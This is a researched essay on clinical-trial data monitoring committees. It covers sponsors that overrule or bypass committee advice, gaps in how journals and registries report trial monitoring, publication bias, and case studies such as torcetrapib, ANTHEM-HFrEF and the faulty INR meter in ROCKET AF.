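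Others can stop or limit a trial without the sponsor's consent. The FDA can halt a drug trial by ordering a clinical hold, an ethics board can withdraw its approval at the hospitals it oversees, and doctors can stop enrolling patients. Calis and colleagues say that a sponsor that rejects a recommendation should promptly send the recommendation and its reasons for rejecting it to the ethics boards and, for a regulated trial, to the regulator, which can then reach their own conclusions.

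This safeguard works only if the sponsor sends the information. Kasenda and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2014) followed 1,017 randomized trials that ethics boards in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Researchers or sponsors ended 253 early, and the boards heard about only 96 of those. Most of these decisions probably did not involve a monitoring committee, since the most common reason was poor recruitment. But a board that does not know a trial has ended is unlikely to know that the sponsor rejected a committee's advice.

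Committee members can also resign. A resignation reveals no results, but it would alarm a regulator who heard of it. In *Data Monitoring Committees: Current issues*, Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets (2018), statisticians with long experience of committees, warn that members who speak out can face lawsuits, partly because their confidentiality agreements usually last well beyond the trial. The paper's model agreement for the sponsor to cover members' legal costs excludes claims that the sponsor itself brings, so it would not protect a member whom the sponsor sued for talking.

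### Torcetrapib and advice that the sponsor took at once

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, which raises HDL or "good" cholesterol, would prevent heart attacks. Its ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk, who all took the statin atorvastatin, and half of them also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later the company announced that it was ending the trial and all other work on the drug. The trial's data monitoring committee had recommended stopping after 82 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 on atorvastatin alone, a difference with a z-score of 2.7.

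Barter and colleagues published the full results in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. By then, 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 in the control group. Patients on the drug also had 25% more heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events, even though their HDL had risen by 72%. Pfizer had reportedly spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, and its shares fell by about a tenth on the first trading day after it halted the trial.

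The chief executive's remarks suggest that the firewall worked, since he would hardly have praised the drug if he had known about the deaths. But the case is an easy test of the advisory system, because the committee's advice matched Pfizer's interest. Once the committee had found the excess deaths, Pfizer had almost no prospect of selling torcetrapib, and every further death would have added to its legal risk.

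### Trials that sponsors stopped to save money

CONVINCE compared a slow-release form of verapamil, a blood-pressure drug, with two older and cheaper drugs in 16,602 people. Its sponsor ended it two years early for commercial reasons, not on its committee's advice. Nobody had unblinded the results by then, so a bad interim result cannot have been the reason. Black and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2003 that 364 people on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs had had a heart attack or stroke or had died from cardiovascular disease. Despite the nearly equal counts, verapamil could have been anything from 12% better to 18% worse, and two more years of data would have narrowed that range.

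In an accompanying editorial, Psaty and Rennie called the decision a broken pact with researchers and patients. Stopping early probably did the participants little direct harm, since they all received real treatment, but they had spent about three years in a trial that could have told doctors more.

In a more recent case, the sponsor stopped a trial soon after the committee advised continuing it. LivaNova tested its implant in people with heart failure. The implant stimulates the vagus nerve, which slows the heart. Two patients received it for each one who did not, and everyone knew who had it (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *ANTHEM-HFrEF Pivotal Study*, a copy of the trial's registry entry). Konstam, Udelson and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Vagal Nerve Stimulation in Patients With Heart Failure and Reduced Ejection Fraction*.

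The company planned to enroll 1,000 patients. After 500, the committee recommended continuing, because the results were neither good enough for an early application to the FDA nor poor enough to stop for futility. According to Sensible Medicine's *When Sponsors Stop Trials Everyone Loses*, a commentary on the trial, the company did its own analysis a few months later and stopped enrollment at 532 patients. Konstam, the trial's lead author, said the decision was financial and had nothing to do with futility, safety or device malfunction.

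Among patients with the implant, 34.6% had died from cardiovascular disease or gone to the hospital with heart failure, compared with 40.2% of those without it. The estimated reduction in risk was 16%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 38% reduction to a 12% increase. The investigators then added an analysis that combined several outcomes and favored the implant. According to Sensible Medicine, that analysis is inconclusive because the investigators had not planned it in advance and because it included quality of life, which patients rated knowing whether they had the implant.

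LivaNova's decision made some business sense. The results correspond to a z-score of about 1.2. If the trial was roughly halfway through and the trend had continued, its chance of ending in a significant benefit was about 30%, by the conditional power formula in the section on stopping rules. That is above the level at which committees usually consider stopping for futility, but a company paying for another 468 patients could reasonably decide it was too low. Investors can put their money into something else, but the roughly 350 people who had agreed to surgery for an implant could not get back what they had contributed.

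### Going on after advice to stop

Argos Therapeutics, a small American company, was testing a personalized vaccine against advanced kidney cancer when its committee recommended stopping the trial for futility in February 2017. Argos consulted the FDA and continued, hoping that the vaccine would show a benefit late because it acted through the immune system. Figlin and colleagues reported in *Clinical Cancer Research* in 2020 that the vaccine had not improved survival. Patients lived for a median of 27.7 months with it and 32.4 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Argos ended the trial in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy that November.

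Argos had a scientific argument for continuing, but it also had little else to sell, and stopping would have hurt it badly. The patients were still receiving a standard cancer drug, and the committee had warned of wasted effort, not danger. Well-documented cases of a company continuing after a clear warning of harm are much harder to find, perhaps because sponsors nearly always heed such warnings, or because the evidence is in confidential minutes.

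Sometimes the sponsor is more cautious than the committee. In late 2003 the Women's Health Initiative's committee could not agree on whether to end its trial of estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. NIH, the public sponsor, decided in February 2004 to stop the trial about a year early, because estrogen was raising the risk of stroke and did not seem to protect the heart. If only the committee could have ended the trial, the women would have kept taking the pills until its members agreed.

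Nobody seems to have measured how often sponsors follow committees' advice. An overall percentage would mislead, because committees mostly recommend continuing. If 20 of 500 reviews ended in advice to stop, and sponsors ignored half of that advice but followed all the rest, they would still follow 98% of recommendations. A useful study would count advice to stop for harm, benefit and futility separately, and would also count the trials that sponsors ended against advice to continue.

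### AstraZeneca and advice about publicity

A sponsor can also disregard its committee by describing the results in a way the members consider wrong. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The committee had already seen later cases, and it wrote to the company and to the government agencies backing the trial. According to *The Washington Post*, which obtained the letter, the members put the vaccine's effectiveness at 69% to 74%.

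Within hours, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases said publicly that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information. The company replied that 17 February was the planned cut-off date for the interim analysis. Two days later it released an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The final report, by Falsey and colleagues in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, gave 74%.

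The vaccine worked well by any of these figures, and 79% was accurate for the older data. But the committee was right to object, because a company that knows newer results are less favorable should not present the older ones as current. The dispute probably damaged public confidence more than a first announcement of 74% would have.

The committee could object effectively because it did not depend on AstraZeneca alone. The Institute had set it up to monitor several government-backed vaccine trials, so the members had someone other than the company to tell. In most company trials, the committee has no one else to tell. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets give details of LIGHT, the diet-drug trial, that show the difference. On the day Orexigen published early results, the trial's committee recommended continuing the trial and keeping the interim results confidential. By then the members knew from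 newer data that the early results were misleading. The release broke earlier agreements, and securities rules did not formally require it, but the committee had no means of correcting the public record.

### Should the advice be binding?

One argument for making the committee's advice binding is that the committee has seen the unblinded results. A blinded company that overrules it can add little about the patients in the trial, and mainly brings its own interests to the decision. Participants also accept risks partly because they expect the trial to answer a question. Psaty and Rennie argue that a company that drops the trial for money takes away what they were promised.

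Opponents reply that the law makes the sponsor responsible for the trial and liable for injuries. A committee with the final say would have power without that responsibility, unless the law made its members liable as well. Few professors would accept that risk for a modest fee, and companies already complain that members are hard to find.

Committees also make mistakes or receive wrong information. Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets describe two trials in which the closed report had the treatment codes reversed, so the drug's results were labeled as the control group's. Both committees noticed because the side effects did not fit, but a less alert committee might have stopped a good trial. *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, an interview study of people who monitored trials in newborn intensive care, quotes one member as saying that "nine out of ten trials are straightforward". In the tenth,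 an apparent effect may come and go as data accumulate, and the members have to judge when to trust it. A mistaken decision to stop is serious because it is almost impossible to reverse. According to Calis and colleagues, even a trial that only pauses recruitment often never regains its earlier pace.

A sponsor may also know things that the committee does not, such as results from its other trials or a fault in how hospitals collected the data. This is a better reason to talk to the committee than to overrule it, because the sponsor can share this information in the open session and stay blinded.

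The case for binding advice depends on what the committee recommends. A sponsor can follow advice to stop for harm simply by ending the trial, and most would do so anyway. Making that advice binding would change few decisions, but it would protect patients from the rare company that would otherwise continue. A duty to continue is different because somebody has to pay for the trial. If a company runs out of money, no committee can make it keep a trial running at 50 hospitals, and companies might start fewer trials if they could never abandon one. Advice to stop for futility or benefit falls in between. A sponsor might reasonably finish a disappointing trial to settle a question, but it should tell patients that the committee advised against it.

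### Arrangements short of binding authority

One compromise would be to suspend enrollment automatically whenever a sponsor rejects advice to stop for harm, until an ethics board or regulator has read the advice. The sponsor could still argue its case during the suspension. The lost recruitment that Calis and colleagues describe is a real drawback, but a small one if the committee is right. Patients already taking the drug would need a decision within days, which a regulator could probably reach faster than dozens of separate ethics boards. The FDA's 2024 draft provides for contact between the agency and a committee when the agency has safety information from another trial, but it would ask the sponsor to arrange it. In a dispute with the sponsor, the committee would need to be able to contact the agency directly.

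Fleming, Ellenberg and DeMets address a different problem, in which a committee believes the sponsor is misleading patients or the public about a trial. They propose a mediator, trusted by both sides, who would hear them in private and then say what information the public should have. Members could then raise their concerns without breaking their contracts. A scientific academy, a professional society or an industry association could choose the mediator. The sponsor would have to agree to take part, and its main motive would be its reputation. That might be enough for a large company like AstraZeneca, whose figures were off by a few points, but it would be less likely to sway a small company that needs good news to survive. An industry association would also be a poor choice to appoint the mediator, since the companies in these disputes may be its members.

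A mediator would be less useful in a dispute about stopping. He would have to see unblinded results and understand the trial within a few days, while patients remained at risk. A regulator already has the staff for this and the legal power to act on its conclusion.

In an editorial on ANTHEM-HFrEF, Dhruva and Kadakia suggested that the FDA address abandoned trials by attaching conditions to the privileges it grants sponsors. The agency had named LivaNova's implant a breakthrough device, a status meant to bring promising products to patients sooner, and had allowed a trial design that could need fewer patients. Under their proposal, a company would have to agree before its main trial on the grounds on which it could later stop the trial. The FDA gives up staff time and accepts some risk in granting these privileges, so it can fairly ask for something in return.

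The proposal's penalty is weak because a company that has given up on a device will not mind losing the device's special status. The condition would have more force if the company also put money aside at the start, at least enough to follow the patients already enrolled and publish their results. That amount would not have paid for ANTHEM-HFrEF's remaining 468 patients. Setting money aside would make trials more expensive to start, which matters most to small companies, but a company that cannot afford to follow its patients to the end should probably not be implanting devices in them.

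## How much do published trials say about their monitoring?

In surveys of medical journals, between 14% and 27% of papers reporting a clinical trial mentioned a data monitoring committee. Many trials never had one, but trial registries suggest that authors also leave out committees that existed. Even papers that mention a committee often omit who its members worked for, how many times they planned to review the results, or what part they played in ending the trial.

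### What the journal surveys found

In *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations*, Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues (2008) found 1,772 randomized trials published in eight leading medical journals from June 2000 to May 2005. Of these, 470 (27%) reported both interim analyses and a committee, and another 116 reported an interim analysis without mentioning a committee. The share reporting any interim analysis ranged from 10% in the *BMJ* to 58% in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Among trials that counted deaths as an outcome, 54% reported an interim analysis, and the other 354 did not report any check of the results before the end.

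Figures for children's trials are lower, although regulators recommend considering a committee when patients are vulnerable. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* (Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa, 2009) examined 648 trials that included children, published between 2005 and 2007 in four general and four pediatric journals. Of these, 89 (14%) reported a committee, under 16 different names, and in some papers the reviewers could not tell whether the group was a monitoring committee. Fernandes and colleagues judged their results comparable to those of a 2004 survey by Sydes and colleagues that covered patients of all ages. A later review by Gates and colleagues found a committee in 18% of 300 randomly chosen pediatric trials.

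### No committee, or no mention of one?

If the heart trial's paper doesn't mention a committee, perhaps nobody compared deaths between the groups until the trial was over. Or the company's own staff may have compared them during the trial, which would raise doubts about every change they made to it. An independent committee may also have met every six months and been left out of the paper to save space. How far to trust the result depends heavily on which of these happened.

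Surveys of published papers cannot distinguish trials that had no monitoring committee from trials that had one but did not report it. Fernandes and colleagues did not contact the trials' authors and expected their figures to underestimate how many committees existed. Tharmanathan and colleagues also drew on separately published papers about the trials' methods, but acknowledged the same weakness.

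Trial registries are more useful because sponsors can state that a trial has no committee. *Data monitoring committees in pediatric randomized controlled trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Machado, Mainoli and colleagues, 2023) covers 13,928 children's trials entered in the US government's registry between 2008 and 2021. Sponsors reported a committee for 39.7% and no committee for 49.0%, and left the question blank for 11.3%.

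The registry figure is more than twice the share in papers on children's trials, which suggests that many papers don't mention their committees. The comparison is rough because the two sets of trials come from different years. The journals that Fernandes and colleagues searched also include some of the most prestigious in medicine, which tend to publish larger trials than the average registry entry. Larger trials should have had more committees, so the real gap may be wider. But sponsors fill in registry entries themselves, and a sponsor might answer yes for an internal group that is not independent.

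The registry also shows that some trials that probably needed a committee did not have one. Sponsors reported at least one death in 145 of the children's trials. Of these, 102 had a committee, 22 did not, and 21 gave no answer. Among 626 double-blind phase 3 trials at several hospitals, the kind that matters most for drug approval, 59% had a committee. Missing answers are becoming more common, at 15% to 19% of entries a year since 2018.

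Protocols can also reveal unreported committees. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, 29% of protocols approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 provided for a committee. That is close to the 27% that Tharmanathan and colleagues found in papers from about the same time. Papers may still omit many committees, because leading journals favor large trials of serious illness, and well over 29% of those probably had one. A better test would follow the same trials from protocol to paper and ask the authors about any differences. None of these surveys did that, although Fernandes and colleagues noticed that some authors had listed several stopping rules in a protocol and only one in the paper.

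### What readers need to know about the monitoring

The table shows how often authors reported each detail in the papers that Fernandes and colleagues reviewed. The totals differ because only some papers mentioned a committee, an interim analysis or early stopping.

| Detail | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| Names of committee members | 67 of 89 |
| Members' affiliations | 25 of 89 |
| Whether members were independent of industry sponsors | 33 of 89 |
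| Number of interim analyses planned | 31 of 62 |
| Number of interim analyses done | 52 of 62 |
| Statistical method for the interim analyses | 33 of 62 |
| Adjustment of the final results for interim analyses | 19 of 62 |
| Clear reason for stopping early | 27 of 32 |
| Committee's part in stopping early | 15 of 32 |

Readers need to know who the committee members were to judge whether they could be objective. Authors usually list the members' names in the acknowledgments, but names alone don't show where members worked, and adding their employers still wouldn't disclose consulting contracts. For example, a list of names would not have told readers that VIGOR's committee chairman owned Merck stock.

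Leaving out the number of interim analyses makes the main result hard to interpret. Suppose the heart trial ends with 258 deaths on the tablet and 307 on placebo. The authors report p = 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold, and do not mention that the committee looked at the results four times before the end. The z-score is about 2.06. Whether the trial succeeded depends on what the committee would have done at those earlier looks:

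- Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, the trial narrowly succeeded.
- Under Pocock's rule, with its stricter final test, the trial failed.
- If there was no rule, and the investigators would have claimed success at any look with p below 0.05, a useless tablet had about a 14% chance of appearing to have an effect.
- If the committee would have stopped the trial only for harm, p = 0.04 means what it normally does.

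A reader given only "p = 0.04" cannot tell these cases apart or know whether the figure has already been adjusted. Reporting the number of looks without the stopping rule would help only a little. Readers should also know how many looks were planned, because the investigators may have added one when the results became promising.

CAPRICORN, a trial of the drug carvedilol in patients whose hearts had been damaged by a heart attack, was reported fully enough to show how a change made during the trial affected its result. Its main outcome was originally death from any cause. The monitoring committee noted that fewer patients were dying than expected, and the steering committee then added a second main outcome, which combined deaths with hospital admissions for heart and circulation problems. The new outcome needed a p-value below 0.045, and the threshold for deaths alone became 0.005. The final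 p-values were 0.30 for the combined outcome and 0.03 for deaths, so the trial missed both targets, although the result for deaths would have met the original one.

Because the investigators reported the change, readers could see that a p-value of 0.03 did not count as a success. Tharmanathan and colleagues consider the change a source of bias, since the committee had seen interim data. That may be too harsh if the committee passed on only the overall death rate, which reveals little about the drug. But committees often know the death rate in each group, and readers cannot tell how much this influenced the advice. The reviewers found 28 trials, with 79,396 participants, in which changes recommended after an interim analysis could have biased the results. In 27 of them, the recommendation concerned the number of patients or the length of the trial.

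Readers also need to know why a trial stopped early. A trial that stopped for benefit probably exaggerates the benefit, and one that stopped because the company ran out of money may be too small to give a clear answer. Trials are usually halted for reasons other than danger. Of the 682 children's trials in the registry that ended early or were on hold, 41% had recruited too slowly and 11% stopped because of their own results. That 11% share was 15.7% among trials with a committee and 7.3% among those without. Committees may have found problems that nobody else was looking for, but riskier trials are also more likely to have a committee.

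Most authors in the table gave a reason for stopping early, but 22 of 32 reported no stopping guidelines set in advance. Only nine mentioned the early end in the title or abstract, and many doctors read no further than the abstract. Fernandes and colleagues found just two papers on trials stopped early that included everything they thought a reader needed.

### What SPIRIT 2025 and CONSORT 2025 require

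The SPIRIT guidelines cover what investigators should write in a trial's protocol, before the trial starts, and the CONSORT guidelines cover what they should write in the paper reporting the results. Both were updated in 2025, and SPIRIT goes into much more detail about monitoring.

Under SPIRIT 2025, investigators should describe in the protocol the committee's membership, role and reporting lines, its members' conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the sponsor and funder. They should also state where to find its charter. If there is no committee, they should explain why the trial doesn't need one. A separate item covers interim analyses and stopping guidelines, including who will see the interim results and who makes the final decision to stop.

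CONSORT has a shorter list, a 30-item checklist that *CONSORT 2025 statement* describes as the minimum authors should report. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the items. Authors should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, report important changes to the trial, give the reason it ended or stopped, and tell readers where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan. No item mentions a monitoring committee.

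That omission matters because a protocol describes only what investigators planned. Readers can't learn from it who served on the committee, how often it met or what it advised. In 2009, Fernandes and two colleagues proposed that CONSORT cover all this, including whether the sponsor followed the committee's advice. One of them, Offringa, also co-wrote the 2025 explanation. If CONSORT had one more item asking authors to describe the committee or state that there was none, readers could tell a missing committee from an unreported one.

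Guidelines do not guarantee good reporting. SPIRIT first appeared in 2013, but only 58% of protocols in a review of trials from 2016 stated whether there would be a committee. CONSORT already had an item on interim analyses when Fernandes and colleagues did their review, but only 9 of the 62 papers that mentioned interim analyses gave all the details the reviewers looked for. However, Hopewell and colleagues cite evidence that trial reports are better in journals that endorse CONSORT. It is probably too early to judge compliance with the 2025 versions, since most trials planned under the new SPIRIT are unlikely to have finished.

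Investigators often have the missing information from the start. Floriani and colleagues (2008) examined 150 protocols for Italian cancer trials from 2000 to 2005, of which 106 included interim analyses. In 86 protocols, the interim analyses were for efficacy. All of these gave the timing, and 94% gave the statistical method. About half of the papers on children's trials that mentioned interim analyses named the method. These were different trials, but the contrast suggests that papers leave out much of the detail in protocols.

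Good reporting also doesn't make the monitoring itself good, though it lets readers see the problems. One of the model passages in the SPIRIT explanation, from a trial of a mosquito repellent in Kenya, lists the committee, the funder, the sponsor and the company SC Johnson among those who will receive the interim data. The passage clearly describes a weak firewall between the sponsor and the data. An older survey cited in the same guide found that a third of protocols for company trials approved in Denmark in 1994 and 1995 gave the sponsor access to accumulating data.

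### Should charters, minutes and closed reports become public?

Charters are the easiest of these documents to publish. *The Case for Access to Data Monitoring Committee Charters* (Zarin, Wittes and colleagues, 2024) recommends posting them on ClinicalTrials.gov when a trial of a new or high-risk treatment ends. The site already holds protocols, consent forms and statistical analysis plans, so the extra work would be small. The paper's co-authors include Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets, who have long defended the confidentiality of interim results.

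Outsiders struggle to get data monitoring committees' charters. Eckstein and colleagues requested the charters of 18 COVID-19 trials published in leading journals and received four. A search of ClinicalTrials.gov found nine more trials but only one charter. Another five charters came from supplements to journal articles. The last three, all from company cancer trials, were in a legal database because lawsuits had forced their release. Litigation is a poor substitute for routine publication because it covers only trials that someone sued over.

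The charters contain rules that readers would want to know. One of the three from litigation, for a breast cancer trial, limited the committee to blinded data and gave it no way to request more. A paper could truthfully state that this trial had a committee, and readers would assume patients were much better protected than they were. In one publicly funded trial, the lead investigators were responsible for preparing the committee's statistical report. Only two of the 13 charters covered disputes between the committee and the people running the trial, and one of those barred members from publicly announcing their recommendation or the sponsor's final decision.

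The main objection to publishing a charter is that outsiders could use its stopping rules to interpret a committee's announcements. Publishing it after the trial ends removes this risk. The investigators of STOP-COPD, another trial quoted in the SPIRIT explanation, planned to put their charter online as soon as recruitment began, so not everyone considers early publication dangerous. Sponsors might write vaguer charters if they knew critics would read them, but a registry could require certain details.

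Publishing minutes is harder to justify, because members may speak less freely if their words could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The 2023 commentary *The Data Monitoring Committee* argues that minutes should give the committee's recommendations and, if necessary, the reasons, without saying who held which opinion. It also opposes recording meetings. Minutes written this way would be fairly safe to publish, but they could hide a serious disagreement. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the advice, the reasons and whether members disagreed, without names.

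Closed reports are the hardest to publish. They may contain unchecked data, and a table about a rare disease could identify a patient. Early figures can also mislead people long after a trial. A lawyer or journalist could quote the excess deaths that ISIS-1's committee saw on atenolol, although the drug turned out to save lives. Regulators and qualified researchers could read the full reports under a confidentiality agreement. For everyone else, a one-page table in the paper's supplement would be enough. It would list the date of each review, the number of patients and deaths by then, whether members saw results by group, what they advised and what the sponsor did. Researchers could then count how often sponsors reject advice.

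The committee could check that table before publication, since its members know what they saw and recommended. Few charters give them such a role. Of the 13 charters that Eckstein and colleagues read, one provided for the committee to contribute to the results paper and another to the application to regulators. Eight mentioned no duties after the trial.

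## Which sponsor biases can a monitoring committee not block?

Most committees have no say in how a sponsor reports a trial, and they often have little say in how it designs one. A committee can keep the company in the heart trial from watching the results as they come in, and it can warn that the tablet is killing people. But the company can still choose a weak comparison treatment at the start or leave a disappointing result unpublished at the end. Members also rely on data that the sponsor's staff and contractors collect, and they may not hear when something is wrong with it.

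### From the first idea to the advertisement

| Stage | What a sponsor can influence | What the committee sees | Could it object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trials it runs and which it avoids | Nothing | No |
| Comparison | The rival drug, its dose and how well doctors use it | The protocol, then the patients' treatment | Yes, ideally before recruitment |
| Patients | Who may enroll | The protocol, then who enrolled | Yes, ideally before recruitment |
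| Outcome | What counts as success, and when | The protocol | Yes, until it sees results by group |
| Data collection | Instruments, forms and checks | The data that come out | Yes, if it learns of a problem |
| Final analysis | Cut-off dates, exclusions and methods | Usually only the plan | Seldom |
| Write-up | Which results come first | Seldom a draft | Seldom |
| Publication | Whether and when a paper appears | What everyone sees | No |
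| Marketing | Which results doctors hear about | What everyone sees | No |

A company can bias a trial without breaking any rule by choosing a weak comparison. Suppose that of every 4,000 heart patients, 300 would die without treatment, 225 on the usual dose of an older drug, 270 on half that dose, and 255 on a new tablet. A trial against the usual dose would show 13% more deaths on the tablet, but a trial against half the dose would show 6% fewer. A committee monitoring the half-dose trial would see no reason to stop it.

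CTTI recommends that members review the protocol before recruitment, when they could object to the half dose. But the company has usually settled the design by then, so they can only advise a change or decline to serve. Once they have seen results by group, they should no longer try to redesign the trial.

A sponsor's choice of outcome can hide a harm. Torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol, but more patients died taking it. A short trial that measured only cholesterol would have looked like a success, with too few deaths for a monitoring committee to notice a pattern.

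After the trial, the sponsor can still choose what to count, as Merck did with VIGOR's unequal cut-off dates.

### Do company-funded trials favor the company?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is a review from Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence. It pooled research comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The review covered 75 papers, 25 of which examined whether the treatment seemed to work. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favorable results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favorable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 other studies reported favorable results, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms came from four papers and was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

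The reviewers also found no difference between company studies and the others in how they randomized patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and company studies were more often properly blinded. They concluded that company studies have a bias that the standard checklists miss. The half-dose trial would have such a bias even if it were perfectly randomized and blinded.

These figures are getting old. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues published a journal version in 2018 under the same title, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, but its search for papers also ended in February 2015.

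The main rival explanation is that companies back better drug candidates. They drop weak drugs after laboratory work and small trials, so the drugs that reach a large trial should succeed more often than average. This probably accounts for part of the gap. The Cochrane reviewers wrote that sponsorship "leads to" favorable results, but their data don't establish causation because trials aren't randomly assigned to funders.

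But the review also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies (0.70 to 0.98). Better drugs would not explain this, because a company with a good drug has no need to claim more than its results show.

A more direct test is to look at trials that compare exactly the same drugs but have sponsors with different financial interests. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, did this for psychiatric drugs and found that a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial. The trials' observable features did not explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency to publish favorable trials and leave out the others, was an important factor.

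Kush Dhody, the head of a contract research company, is quoted in Drug Discovery News warning that the result may not extend beyond psychiatric drugs. The caution is fair because psychiatric trials usually rely on ratings of symptoms, and the differences between drugs are often small, so bias can change a trial's outcome more easily than when the trial counts deaths. Even so, the better-candidates explanation cannot account for Oostrom's result.

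### The antidepressant trials that doctors did not read about

To measure publication bias, researchers need a list of all trials, including unpublished ones. The FDA has such a list for each drug it approves, because companies must give it the results of all their phase 2 and phase 3 trials. In 2008 Erick Turner and others used the FDA's records to check the published record on 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) summarizes that work and repeats it for four newer drugs.

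The first set contained 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered about half of them positive, and journals reported nearly all of those accurately. Journals reported only 4 of the other 37 in line with the FDA's judgment. The rest went unpublished or appeared in a form that conflicted with it. The results of 23 trials were missing altogether, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

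The missing trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were. Turner and colleagues found a benefit of 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. At 0.31, the average patient on one of these drugs did better than about 62% of patients on placebo, while a doctor who read the journals would have thought it was 66%.

The second set covered 30 trials of drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 others (47%, up from 11% in the first set). The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved.

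Two of the remaining trials, both of desvenlafaxine, had no significant result on their planned main analyses but were published as a success. The article combined them and handled patients who dropped out with a respectable but unplanned method, which produced a significant benefit. It opened its results with the combined finding and did not report the two separate failures until the fifth page of that section.

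A committee would have made no difference to any of this, because doctors would still not have read about the unpublished trials even if it had monitored each one perfectly.

### The faulty meter in ROCKET AF

ROCKET AF compared rivaroxaban, sold as Xarelto, with the older blood thinner warfarin in more than 14,000 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, ran the trial and developed the drug with Bayer. Doctors have to keep adjusting a patient's dose of warfarin, since too little allows clots and too much causes bleeding. They set the dose using a blood test called the INR, which measures how slowly the blood clots. The trial aimed to keep warfarin patients' INR between 2 and 3.

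A doctor who saw ordinary INR readings could have guessed who was taking warfarin. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Xarelto* (2016) describes how the trial prevented this. Hospitals used a portable meter, the INRatio, that displayed only a seven-digit code. The doctor entered the code into an automated system, which returned the real reading for a patient on warfarin and an invented one for a patient on rivaroxaban. Except in emergencies, doctors were not to measure INR in any other way that could break the blinding. This kept the trial blinded but left doctors dependent on one meter.

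The trial had also sent blood samples to a central laboratory at weeks 12 and 24 to study rivaroxaban's effect on clotting. When the companies finally compared the laboratory's INR readings with the meter's for patients on warfarin, the meter's were about 13% lower on average. With an error of that size, a patient with a true INR of 3.4 would show about 3.0, and the doctor would see no reason to reduce the dose. Some patients on warfarin may therefore have bled because they were taking too much, which would have made rivaroxaban look safer.

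*Manufacturer failed to disclose faulty device in rivaroxaban trial* (Cohen, 2016) reports that members of the executive committee, which ran the trial, questioned the meter's accuracy in emails to Janssen in 2007, soon after the trial began. In February 2008 Janssen invited doctors who distrusted a reading to send blood for rechecking. They sent 149 samples, 71 of them from patients on warfarin, and Janssen's lawyers later acknowledged 16 inconsistent results, which Cohen calculates as 23% of the warfarin samples. That was a good reason to investigate further, though it doesn't measure the meter's overall error, because doctors sent only the samples they were suspicious of.

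Cohen found that Janssen did not give these results to the monitoring committee. Peter Rothwell, an Oxford neurologist who served on the committee, had "no memory of the board being told about the programme" and said members should have known if the sponsor had doubts. Janssen replied that it had shared data with health authorities and the committee, without saying whether this included the rechecks. Bayer told the European regulator that the committee had reviewed INR data regularly.

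These accounts are compatible, since members could have studied the meter's readings throughout the trial without learning that doctors distrusted them. It seems likely that nobody told the members before the trial ended, though Rothwell was speaking years later and the committee's minutes might show otherwise.

The committee could hardly have discovered the meter's fault from the results. Low readings made patients' treatment look better controlled than it was, and the rate of major bleeding on warfarin, about 3.5 cases per 100 patients a year, was close to the rates in similar trials. The independent statisticians could have exposed the problem by comparing the laboratory samples with the meter's readings, without unblinding anyone else, but the committee would have needed a reason to request the comparison.

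### How well do other safeguards fill the gaps?

Registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its planned outcome measures unnoticed. Medical journal editors announced in 2004 that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and post their results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the better reporting of newer antidepressants, though lawsuits and publicity might have achieved much of it anyway, in their view. Oostrom's findings suggest that registration may reduce the sponsor's advantage.

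Enforcement of the rules on registering trials and reporting their results is weak. By 2022 US authorities had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for late or missing results uncollected, and many journals still published unregistered trials. Turner and colleagues favor having journals accept or reject a study before anyone knows its results. More than 300 journals offered this, but few major medical journals did. None of these measures would stop a company from openly registering a trial that compares its drug with half the usual dose of an older one.

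Regulators can examine patient records and the original analysis plan. In ARISTOTLE, a trial of the blood thinner apixaban, FDA reviewers found that the companies could not show that patients had received the right pills, according to *The New England Journal of Medicine*'s blog. Some patients might have received two active drugs and others two placebos. The FDA delayed approval because of this uncertainty.

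ROCKET AF shows a limit of regulatory review, since the FDA cannot examine data it doesn't know about. The agency asked Janssen about the meter's accuracy in March 2011, and lawyers suing the company say its reply left out both the rechecks and the laboratory samples. Janssen did not answer Cohen's questions about this.

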